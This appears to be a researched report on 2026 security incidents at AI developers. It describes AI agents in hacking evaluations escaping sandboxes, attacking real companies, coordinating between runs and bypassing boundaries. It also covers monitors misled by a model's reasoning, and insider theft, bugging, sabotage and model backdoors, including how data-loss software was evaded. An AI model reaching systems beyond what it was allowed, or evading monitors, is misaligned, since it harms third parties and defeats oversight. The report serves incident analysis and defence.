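In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security research firm IANS reads OpenAI's report as evidence of gaps in monitoring and governance. This reading fits the dates well. The alert of 19 July came 54 days after the first sighting, and staff investigated two other alerts in that time. OpenAI calls the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which may be a fair description of the agents' behaviour. It is less convincing as a description of the company's response, because executives had also received the email from two employees who thought OpenAI was monitoring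 its tests poorly.

### What OpenAI plans to change

OpenAI has removed Artifactory from its research environment. It is limiting outbound connections from its research clusters to an approved list, and it bars high-risk runs from reaching the internet, even indirectly through another service. The sandbox and the whole cluster have separate network controls, so an agent that gets past the sandbox's controls still faces the cluster's. By November, OpenAI said it had restructured its research systems in this way.

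The new monitoring includes sensors on the machines and models that read agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI wants to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning, and the most severe alerts will page someone at any hour. If the staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building tools that would stop every run of a test or agent at once, and tools that would end a test if nobody answers the page.

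The rule about pausing is a real change because a run would continue after an alert only if staff could show that the alert was false. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. That alert was genuine, so the new rule, had it applied, should have led to a pause, although someone could still have called the alert false because hacking is normal in a hacking test.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This may well be true, but staff had already investigated genuine alerts on 27 June and 5 July, so another alert around 10 July would have helped only if somebody had responded to it differently.

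For this reason, the planned changes to incident response seem more important than the extra monitoring. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to bypass a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs, both of which had occurred by 27 June. The company also promises to decide who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Its report does not yet assign these decisions to particular roles, so it is hard to judge whether the on-call engineer will have the authority to stop an important run overnight.

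### The environment that four developers shared

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents found among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's models had gained access to three organisations' systems, and in the worst case one model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. All three involved the test environment of Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of what it calls a misunderstanding with Irregular.

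Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is based in Tel Aviv, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). Its other customers soon reported incidents too.

| Developer | When the tests ran | How the developer learned of the incidents | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, and from April | Its own searches in July and August | 30 July; September for the January case |
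| OpenAI | Not stated | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August |
| Google | May 2026 | It says it detected them in July | 18 September |

OpenAI (2026) names Irregular in its own account. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Meta said that it was investigating and that its model had exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed sources who said the model had also changed the other company's internal systems.

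Google confirmed its incidents to news agencies after The Wall Street Journal reported them. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* identifies Irregular as the firm that ran the test. Irregular's spokesperson agreed that the same problem had affected the other developers, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

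Irregular was involved in all four companies' cases. Whether they all used the same setup depends on whether "setup" means the testing environment or the exercise run in it. Several of them seem to have shared the environment, since OpenAI reports that Irregular told it about related incidents at other developers "from the same testing environment".

Irregular also reused at least one exercise. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, describes a scenario in which the model helps a dishonest employee steal data from an invented company. Irregular gave the company a name that matched a real web domain, and several customers' models attacked that domain. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a match of this kind, so their models may have attacked the same organisation.

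However, Irregular attributes the whole issue to "a single evaluation scenario", which conflicts with Anthropic's statement that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, raised a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The difference matters for judging the repair, because Irregular could quickly withdraw one faulty scenario, but an internet connection left open in the environment could affect any scenario that ran there.

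Google's cases make the single-scenario explanation harder to assess. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that all three companies shared names with invented companies, while Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* mentions this for only one. Irregular has not published the total number of incidents, and Woodward noted that its post gives no dates and does not name anyone responsible for the repairs.

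Irregular's environment worked rather like a dependency for its customers, because one mistake by the supplier reached all of them. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) pointed out how many leading developers trusted this one start-up. But a shared supplier can also warn all its customers. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. The developers who had copied faulty code between model servers had no supplier to pass on such a warning.

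Google decided not to announce its incidents because, it said, its safety measures had worked. In all three cases the model stopped once it identified the company as real, but it had already entered the company's systems. Irregular had told the other affected developers about the fault in July, so they may have learned little from a Google announcement. Other companies might have learned something, just as OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start its search.

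### Why nobody noticed for three months

The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents happened in April. Anthropic found all three on 24 July, a day after the search began. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were connected to the internet.

The misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic probably explains most of the delay. Irregular deliberately allows controlled internet access in some tests to make them more realistic, since real attackers use the internet. An engineer there who noticed a connection might therefore have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic believed the environment was closed and had no particular reason to look for outside traffic. Irregular now plans to write down each test's setup and assumptions and agree on them with the customer, which suggests that the earlier arrangements were unclear.

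The attacks were also rare. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it searched. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. But the open connection must have been much more common than the attacks. An engineer could have found it without reading any transcripts, by trying to load a public web page from one of the affected machines.

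Another reason reading transcripts was slow and unreliable is that normal activity in a hacking test, such as scanning a network and trying passwords, would be suspicious in most companies. Irregular says that existing monitoring tools flag most of this legitimate activity as dangerous. It typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of thousands of simulations or more, so people could check few of the alarms by hand. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved this problem before selling its services.

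The victims did not raise the alarm either. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Irregular says the company with the matching name lacked several common security practices.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately connected one of its tests to the internet. The test started on 25 July, and on 28 July the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers by models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour. The institute's preparation was also imperfect, because it had not told the models clearly how they could use the internet. But it knew about the connection and was monitoring the traffic, which may be why it detected the problem in three days instead of three months.

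Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed for even longer, from January until August. In July, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search its transcripts so that it could report quickly, but the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Employees found these runs while gathering material for outside reviewers. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had a model examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

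### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It has since resumed them and has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic says it also follows internally.

By default, the sandbox should connect only to the model being tested, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. The tester should verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision, with no internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox. The connection check would very probably have exposed Irregular's mistake. The escape attempt is meant more to find hidden flaws, like those in OpenAI's package server.

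**Test designers should confirm that each task has a solution.** Agents that cannot complete a task as intended often look for another way, which may take them outside the test. Two of Anthropic's first three incidents began after a model had trouble reaching its simulated target. OpenAI found stronger evidence in ExploitGym. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of its 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Some of the 198 may be very difficult rather than impossible. A designer who knows the answer to a puzzle can easily confirm that it is solvable, but a task based on a newly found software flaw may have no known solution, and the only sure way to prove that it has one is to solve it.

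The prompt should list the permitted targets and actions, and state limits as instructions. Anthropic recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the sandbox is misconfigured, while the statement about access becomes false and may lead the model to treat a real website as part of the simulation.

A monitor given the test's limits should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and should alert a person and end the test if the model exceeds those limits. Anthropic later tried several monitors on its incidents, and those that can block an action during a run caught the behaviour reliably. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the case involving Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment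 as simulated. Network traffic is especially useful because a recorded connection to a public address is harder to dismiss as part of a simulation.

These rules address the known failures well, but they leave testers to check their own environments and set no deadline for reporting an incident. They also don't cover who at the developer may approve a test with reduced safeguards. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised that question in a letter to Meta about its incident. OpenAI has promised to review its arrangements with outside testers, including how it assesses requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, when a test must stop, and how each side notifies the other.

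Irregular says it has fixed the faults and is preparing a paper on good practice. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the company has published few details of the fixes.

### Whether Anthropic's own security contributed

Anthropic states that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor" in the three incidents it disclosed in July. This is right in a narrow sense. The tests ran on separate machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, and the models could reach the internet without breaking through any barrier. Better protection for Anthropic's code or model weights would not have prevented the incidents.

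In the same post, however, Anthropic admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", namely the configuration of the environment. It says it lacked explicit limits in the prompt, a process for verifying that the sandbox was closed, and monitoring that could intervene. Anthropic could have provided or demanded all three. It wrote the prompt itself, and it could have asked Irregular to demonstrate the isolation before the first run.

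The claim therefore holds only if "internal security" excludes supervising suppliers. That exclusion is odd for a company whose suppliers run its unreleased models with the safeguards off. Anthropic itself calls the incidents partly a failure of operational security, and it wrote in its July post that measures on both sides could have prevented them or made them less likely.

The company says the gap arose because the security effort that began in April overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. For most evaluations, its only check was software that reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. At least some of the incidents happened while the effort was under way.

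Anthropic has changed its mind about how much to blame the configuration. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin objected that the company had also told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and had later retreated from this claim. In September, Anthropic concluded that its models had been too ready to interpret evidence in favour of continuing, and too willing to risk harm. It still believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. These conclusions are compatible, because either a closed sandbox or a better-behaved model would have prevented the incidents.

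### METR's review

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. Interviews with employees could be the most useful part, because they could reveal why nobody had checked the connection, which a transcript of a model's actions can't show.

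No findings from this investigation seem to have appeared by early November. METR published two other reports on Anthropic in the autumn, which are easy to confuse with it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, assesses part of a company report from August. It relies on that report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. METR's report of 5 November concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that it is separate from the investigation of the incidents. The only public accounts of the misunderstanding that left the connection open are still those of Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company has explained who told whom what.

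## Employees who stole, spied or sabotaged: cases at Google, OpenAI, ByteDance and xAI

An employee who means harm already has access and can learn which activity her employer monitors. The best-documented case at an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of planting a recording device at OpenAI, but the charge is unproven. The main sources on the ByteDance and xAI cases are the companies themselves.

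### What Linwei Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. His programs helped graphics chips run efficiently, and he had access to confidential documents on the chips, the machines that hold them and the software that manages them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. That is about 20 a week, which might not look unusual for an engineer who regularly reads design documents.

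Many of the files described Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips it designs for AI work. Others covered a custom network card and the software that divides work among thousands of chips. A competitor could have used these trade secrets to build a faster or cheaper data centre, but would still have had to train its own models because the secrets included no model weights.

Published figures for the size of the theft vary. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), the first in the case, counted just over 500 files. After the trial, prosecutors cited more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) gives a total of 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. The 105 are probably documents, not pages, since prosecutors counted more than 2,000 pages with trade secrets.

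### How he got past Google's checks

Ding passed some of Google's checks simply because he was a genuine employee, and he evaded others. The table follows the prosecutors' account.

| Google's check | How Ding got past it |
|---|---|
| Only staff whose work required the documents could open them | His work required them |
| Two-factor login and registered devices | He used his own account and work laptop |
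| Software that monitored data leaving the network | He pasted the contents into new files first |
| Badge readers at building entrances | A colleague scanned his badge while he was in China |
| A confidentiality agreement and regular training | He signed the agreement and ignored it |

Google's monitoring software, usually called data loss prevention, failed to stop Ding. He copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes, a note-taking program on his laptop, then turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes this as a way around the software.

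Prosecutors do not explain why the method worked, but data loss prevention software often recognises a document by its confidentiality label or checksum. Pasting the text into a note removes the label, and a PDF made from the note has a different checksum. Software that compares the text can still find a match, although it takes more computing and raises more false alarms. Google could also have blocked uploads from work laptops to personal accounts, whatever the files contained.

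Least privilege would have helped only if Ding had more access than his job required. His lawyers argued at trial that a wide range of Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, Infobae reports. Prosecutors said Google restricted the documents to people with relevant duties. Both could be true, because thousands of people at Google may have had relevant duties.

### Three weeks in December 2023

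Google first detected a much smaller upload, which Ding made to a second personal account on 2 December 2023 while he was in China. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave Google. He then signed a statement that he had deleted every copy of Google's confidential information in his possession.

He did not mention the 1,000 earlier files. He also did not mention Rongshu, a Chinese start-up whose chief executive had offered him the job of chief technology officer in June 2022, or Zhisuan, the company he had since founded in Shanghai. A Zhisuan document included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform.

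On 14 December Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. Google suspended his access only after learning, around 29 December, that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old.

Google's systems had recorded employees' file transfers all along, so a search on 8 December would probably have found the same uploads. The delay mattered because, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which must have been after he signed the statement about deletion. Google most clearly lacked a rule requiring a search of an employee's whole history after one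 suspicious upload, rather than a promise from the employee.

The badge scans should have given Google another warning. Google compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in, and alerted its security team if the two conflicted. Someone scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on 4, 6 and 8 December, while he was in China. Investigators discovered this from surveillance footage at the end of the month. The indictment does not mention an alert, perhaps because Ding did not log in from China on those days.

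### From fourteen convictions to seven

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The jury took three hours to convict him of all fourteen, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

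Judge Vince Chhabria set aside the seven espionage convictions on 20 August 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding, at the time of the copying, knew or intended that it would benefit China's government. The evidence seems to have fallen short because of its timing. Ding told a Chinese government talent programme that his product would help the country build computing infrastructure in an application he wrote in December 2023, months after the main uploads ended.

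On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay Google about $189,000 for its losses, plus a fine. The fine is $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, and $25,000 according to Business Today (2026).

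Chhabria's descriptions of the theft differ. In August, he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing twelve days later, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Perhaps he thought the copying was systematic but the plan for using the files was disorganized.

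MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction and that the US State Department has put sanctions on his business network. An October 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished by Mint, still says he gave the material to China. The remaining convictions establish that he stole it, but not that he gave it to China's government.

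### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized device behind a television in a San Francisco conference room. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) does not explain why the team looked there.

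According to the criminal complaint, the device was a small programmable computer, sold on Amazon for $24, with a microphone and a detachable camera. OpenAI called it "sophisticated". Any sophistication was probably in the software, because such a computer does nothing until someone programs it.

Prosecutors accuse Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, of building and planting it. They say he asked a productivity tool which rooms the company's leaders used and where they met outside partners. Someone used an AI chatbot account associated with his wife to ask about capturing audio and encrypting a memory card. OpenAI's cameras recorded him near the room in late September. The room had no camera until early October, when a new one allegedly filmed him checking behind the television.

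The complaint has important gaps. Nobody filmed the device being installed, and OpenAI recovered no files from its memory card, so there is no public evidence that it captured a conversation. Prosecutors may also have to show who typed the questions into the wife's account. Their strongest evidence seems to be the October footage, if they have described it accurately.

The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. He is charged with illegally using an electronic device to intercept spoken communications. His lawyer, William Pernik, has pointed out that prosecutors have not accused Alfozan of stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. They could still add charges, as they did in Ding's case, where four counts became fourteen. But Ding's case also shows how hard it can be to prove that somebody acted for a foreign government, and the recording charge does not require proof of who wanted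 the information.

Pernik called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said he would contest the emerging account of his client. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen and a permanent resident of the United States. Prosecutors note in the complaint that he, his wife and another relative had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. Pernik said Alfozan had booked the flight beforehand and would not flee, and asked people not to make assumptions based on nationality. The court scheduled a hearing for 19 October.

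OpenAI dismissed the employee it had identified and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not cover what a microphone in the room could have picked up during a leadership meeting, such as an algorithmic insight, a model's release date, or weaknesses that worry the company.

If the allegations are true, Alfozan relied mostly on physical access. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, and prosecutors say he had no authority to enter it, but restricting who can book a room does not physically keep others out. A lock that opened only for the people named in the booking, or a camera at the entrance, would have made an intruder easier to stop or identify.

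The alleged question about meeting rooms would have been nearly useless as a warning, because employees ask where meetings are all the time. It became useful after the device was found, when investigators could look for people who had shown an interest in that room. OpenAI says it used AI to find the culprit. Keeping records of ordinary questions makes such searches possible, but it somewhat reduces the privacy of every employee who asks one.

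Before the arrest, OpenAI had trained its staff to resist outside spies. In one scenario, Mint reports, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and gradually asks about work. The company also tells staff to wipe whiteboards, in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Such training helps honest employees recognise an approach, but it does little to stop a colleague who has already decided to spy, and Google's training did not stop Ding.

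### ByteDance's dismissed intern

On 19 October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, publicly confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training in a research project. He worked in the team that develops technology for the company's advertising and other commercial products. ByteDance had dismissed him in August and informed his university and an industry association.

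In a later notice, which Chinese media reported in November 2024, the company also said that he had been unhappy with how the team allocated its resources, and that he wrote and altered code to attack the team's training jobs in June and July. If the company is right, his grievance was a common one in AI research, where colleagues compete for a limited number of chips.

According to one online rumour, the attack affected more than 8,000 graphics chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called this seriously exaggerated and said the intern had not affected its commercial products or its main language models.

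Anonymous posts also claimed that the intern had hidden commands in a shared model file, so that they ran when colleagues loaded it. The method is plausible because loading a pickle file can run code, but ByteDance's statement did not confirm that he used it. Messages attributed to him blamed somebody else for the damage.

In November 2024 ByteDance sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. The court does not seem to have published a judgment, so the company's claims about his motive and the damage remain allegations.

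According to ByteDance, the intern could change code that his colleagues' training jobs used. Requiring a second person to approve changes to shared code would have made this harder, as would separate permissions for each project. Loading models only from safetensors files would have blocked the method described in the anonymous posts.

The company's October statement did not explain how it had found him. It probably noticed failing jobs, but these are weak evidence of sabotage because training runs often crash or give worse results than expected for innocent reasons. If a researcher's model scores 60 on Monday and 57 on Tuesday, she will probably suspect her own settings before she suspects a colleague. A record of who changed each file and a known-good copy of the code would let her check both explanations.

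### Two unauthorised changes to Grok

The changes at xAI required less technical skill because Grok's standing instructions are ordinary text. Anyone who can edit them can change what the chatbot tells millions of people.

In February 2025, users who asked Grok about its instructions found one to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, explained on X that an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. The company removed it. By Babuschkin's account, the employee made the change deliberately and was careless about xAI's rules, but did not intend to harm the company.

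The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that somebody had modified the instructions to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies. It did not name the person or give a motive.

Both times, the weakness was that a single employee could change Grok's live instructions. By May, xAI had a review process for such changes, but the company admitted that the person had bypassed it. To enforce the review, the software that updates Grok has to require two-person approval that no individual can switch off.

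xAI promised additional checks so that employees could not change the instructions without review. It also began publishing the instructions on GitHub and said it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publication lets outsiders spot a suspicious line, provided that the published text matches what Grok actually receives. Round-the-clock monitoring would be most useful for changes made in the middle of the night.

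These measures targeted unauthorised changes, but a reviewer can still approve an update without noticing everything it restores. The measures did not prevent the July 2025 episode, when, according to xAI, a code update accidentally restored old instructions.

### Staff who leave for a competitor

More disputes over departing staff have become public than cases of spying or sabotage. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. The following month xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of recruiting xAI's staff to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. According to Mint, OpenAI and Apple have also been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs.

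A lawsuit of this kind contains one side's allegations, and the company bringing it may also want to discourage other employees from leaving. Employees can lawfully take their general skills to a new job, and it is often unclear whether a researcher's memory of why an experiment failed is a skill or a trade secret. Copied files are easier to judge because copying leaves records. The employees in these cases used their normal access, and the most useful control is a check of recent downloads when somebody resigns, preferably before their last day. In Ding's case, the news from Beijing prompted Google's search three days after he resigned.

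### Why detected cases are a biased sample

These cases are public because something exposed the people involved, so employees who do the same things more discreetly may never appear in a court document.

| Case | What exposed it | A similar act that might have stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | An upload from China and a public investor pitch | Memorising a few key designs |
| The device at OpenAI | Security staff found the hardware | An invited participant passing on what executives said |
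| The intern at ByteDance | Probably failing training jobs | A change that made results slightly worse |
| Grok in May 2025 | Strange replies in public | A change affecting a rarely discussed subject |

Methods of theft that companies detect more easily look more common than they are. Suppose employees steal documents 20 times, 10 by uploading files and 10 by photographing a screen. If companies catch half of the uploads and a tenth of the photographs, they will know of five uploads and one photograph. A company that relied on those six cases would spend most of its security budget on uploads, the method it already detects best.

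The same bias affects beliefs about who steals. Google limited the network access of employees travelling to China, Iran and North Korea, and the first upload it noticed came from China. Companies that watch some employees more closely will catch more of them, even if the others steal just as often. Some officials in the Trump administration consider the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a security risk. A handful of prosecutions cannot show how large that risk is or how it compares with the risk from other staff.

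Companies also choose which cases to publicise. An employer may prefer a quiet dismissal to a trial that reveals its weaknesses. OpenAI did not tell the public about the 2023 intrusion, and ByteDance issued its statement two months after the dismissal, when rumours were already spreading. xAI could hardly keep its case quiet, because anyone on X could read Grok's replies.

These cases don't show how many others go unnoticed. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses security threats for companies, told The Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". That would mean companies catch about one in seven, but the article gives no data for the estimate, and his firm benefits from concern about the problem. A company could better estimate its own detection rate by having a few trusted employees copy harmless marked documents in different ways, without warning the security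 team, and counting how many attempts the team notices.

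## How researchers assess the insider threat at AI developers

Nobody publishes a count of malicious or careless insiders at AI developers, and the public cases are too few and too biased to derive one from. Researchers rely instead on general surveys of data breaches, on reasoning about what access an attack would need, and on what security specialists have learned about staff in other fields. The surveys cover by far the most cases, but those cases differ from the ones AI developers fear most.

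### What breach surveys count

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual survey by the American telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between late 2024 and late 2025. Almost a hundred organisations contributed data, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. The share of breaches that involved insiders depends on how "insider" is defined.

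| Share of breaches | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3% | Misuse of access by someone who legitimately has it |
| 8% | Errors, such as a misconfigured server |
| 12% | Any insider, malicious or careless |
| 62% | Any human element, including staff whom an outsider tricked |

The 12% figure comes from SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*, a security vendor's summary that gives 18% for the year before. Over two years, misuse of access fell from 8% to 3% of breaches, and errors fell from 25% to 8%. These declines are weak evidence that employees have become more honest or more careful. The full report, Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), explains that the company now collects more data in bulk on extortion, espionage and ransomware campaigns. Adding outside attacks to the data lowers insiders' share of breaches even if insiders' behavior hasn't changed.

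The share also varies by industry, from 5% in manufacturing to 22% in education. Verizon warns that reporting rules and sample sizes affect such comparisons. An industry that must report every misdirected letter will appear to have more careless staff than one that doesn't have to. No industry category is narrow enough to isolate AI developers.

A bigger problem is how Verizon defines a breach. It counts only confirmed disclosures of data to an unauthorised party, which leaves out the sabotage that ByteDance alleged and the unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions. The survey also counts a misaddressed spreadsheet and a stolen set of model weights as one breach each. The 12% is a share of breaches, so it does not measure the chance that a given employee will cause one.

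Verizon's figures on carelessness are more useful to an AI developer. The use of unapproved AI services has become the third most common non-malicious insider action in records from data loss prevention software. Employees sent source code to these services more often than any other kind of material, and 3.2% of the violations involved research and technical documents. At an AI developer, such a document might contain an algorithmic insight, and the service might belong to a competitor.

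### Tampering with a model from inside

An insider can also harm a developer by changing its model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, June 2026) examines secret or unauthorised changes that affect how a model behaves. The mildest kind makes the model less capable or slower to run, which a developer can usually detect by comparing the model's test results with those of earlier versions. A consistent political bias is also fairly easy to find, because it shows up whenever someone asks about the subject.

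A backdoor is harder to find. The model behaves normally until it encounters a particular trigger, such as a phrase, and then does something harmful, so ordinary tests may never reveal the backdoor. Backdoors are already possible. A model with a secret loyalty would need no trigger, because it would work towards the attacker's aims by itself and conceal them. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models cannot do this but may be able to in the near future.

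Whether an attacker needs inside access depends largely on which training data they want to change. A model first learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it public, so an outsider can publish malicious material and hope it gets past the developer's filters. Developers then refine the model's behaviour with smaller, mostly private sets of examples and ratings. Tampering with those usually requires an insider, who may also be able to see how the filters work. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this private data less carefully because they underestimate the threat from their own staff.

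Researchers have better evidence for outside attacks than for inside ones. They cite a security researcher who, in 2025, weakened the safety guardrails of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories, without needing access to the company. They cite no employee who has planted a backdoor in a leading model, so their argument for the insider threat rests mainly on what insiders could do with their access.

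Legitimate access and knowledge of gaps in monitoring make an insider's attack more likely to succeed, but the risk of prosecution discourages people from trying. This helps explain why Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as "moderately likely" attackers. The deterrent may be weaker than it seems, since they note that the main US computer-crime law is untested against employees who subvert a model through authorised access. They rate foreign states as the most likely attackers, but a state may recruit an employee, who then belongs in both categories. They also rate terrorist organisations "moderately likely", although they expect them to manage only crude attacks. The label therefore roughly indicates how likely an attempt is, and it cannot be converted into a number of incidents.

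Executives are a special case because many security controls depend on them. A chief executive can often override a rule, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the people who review that access. She might also have an unusually strong motive if her company suddenly had a far more capable model than anyone else. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as companies whose powerful leaders had too little accountability. Those scandals involved deceiving customers, regulators or investors, so they are better evidence of weak oversight than of a wish to build a secretly loyal model.

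Two-person approval does little to restrain an executive if the second person reports to her. Approval from someone she cannot dismiss would be a stronger control. Junior researchers have less authority, but they work directly with training data and weights, and their actions attract less attention, so they need different controls.

Banerjee and Aarne propose that companies require several people to authorise changes to training data and filters, and that they keep logs nobody can alter. Signed checksums can show whether somebody has replaced a finished model's weights. They are much less useful during training, because the constantly changing weights leave no stable version to compare. A developer can also plant known malicious samples that its filters should catch. If the samples get through, somebody may have weakened the filters.

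Another proposal is to divide work on the filters between teams so that no single insider understands all of them. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this lowers productivity and gives unusual power to the few people who still have to understand all the filters. They also recommend examining finished models for hidden behaviour and monitoring them in use, but consider the methods for both underdeveloped.

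### Vetting staff and reporting the risk

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) ranks the most important security work, based on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts. It says companies and governments should cooperate on better vetting of people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. Cooperation makes sense because a company can check an applicant's references but normally cannot see intelligence about whom a foreign service has approached. Vetting is not among the paper's top ten priorities, the first of which is a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by states.

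The ranking is based on expert opinion, not on measurements of how often each problem occurs. Several contributors work for Irregular, the testing firm involved in the 2026 incidents, and the agenda discloses that some of its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. This conflict of interest matters more for the recommendation on security audits, which Irregular sells, than for the one on staff vetting.

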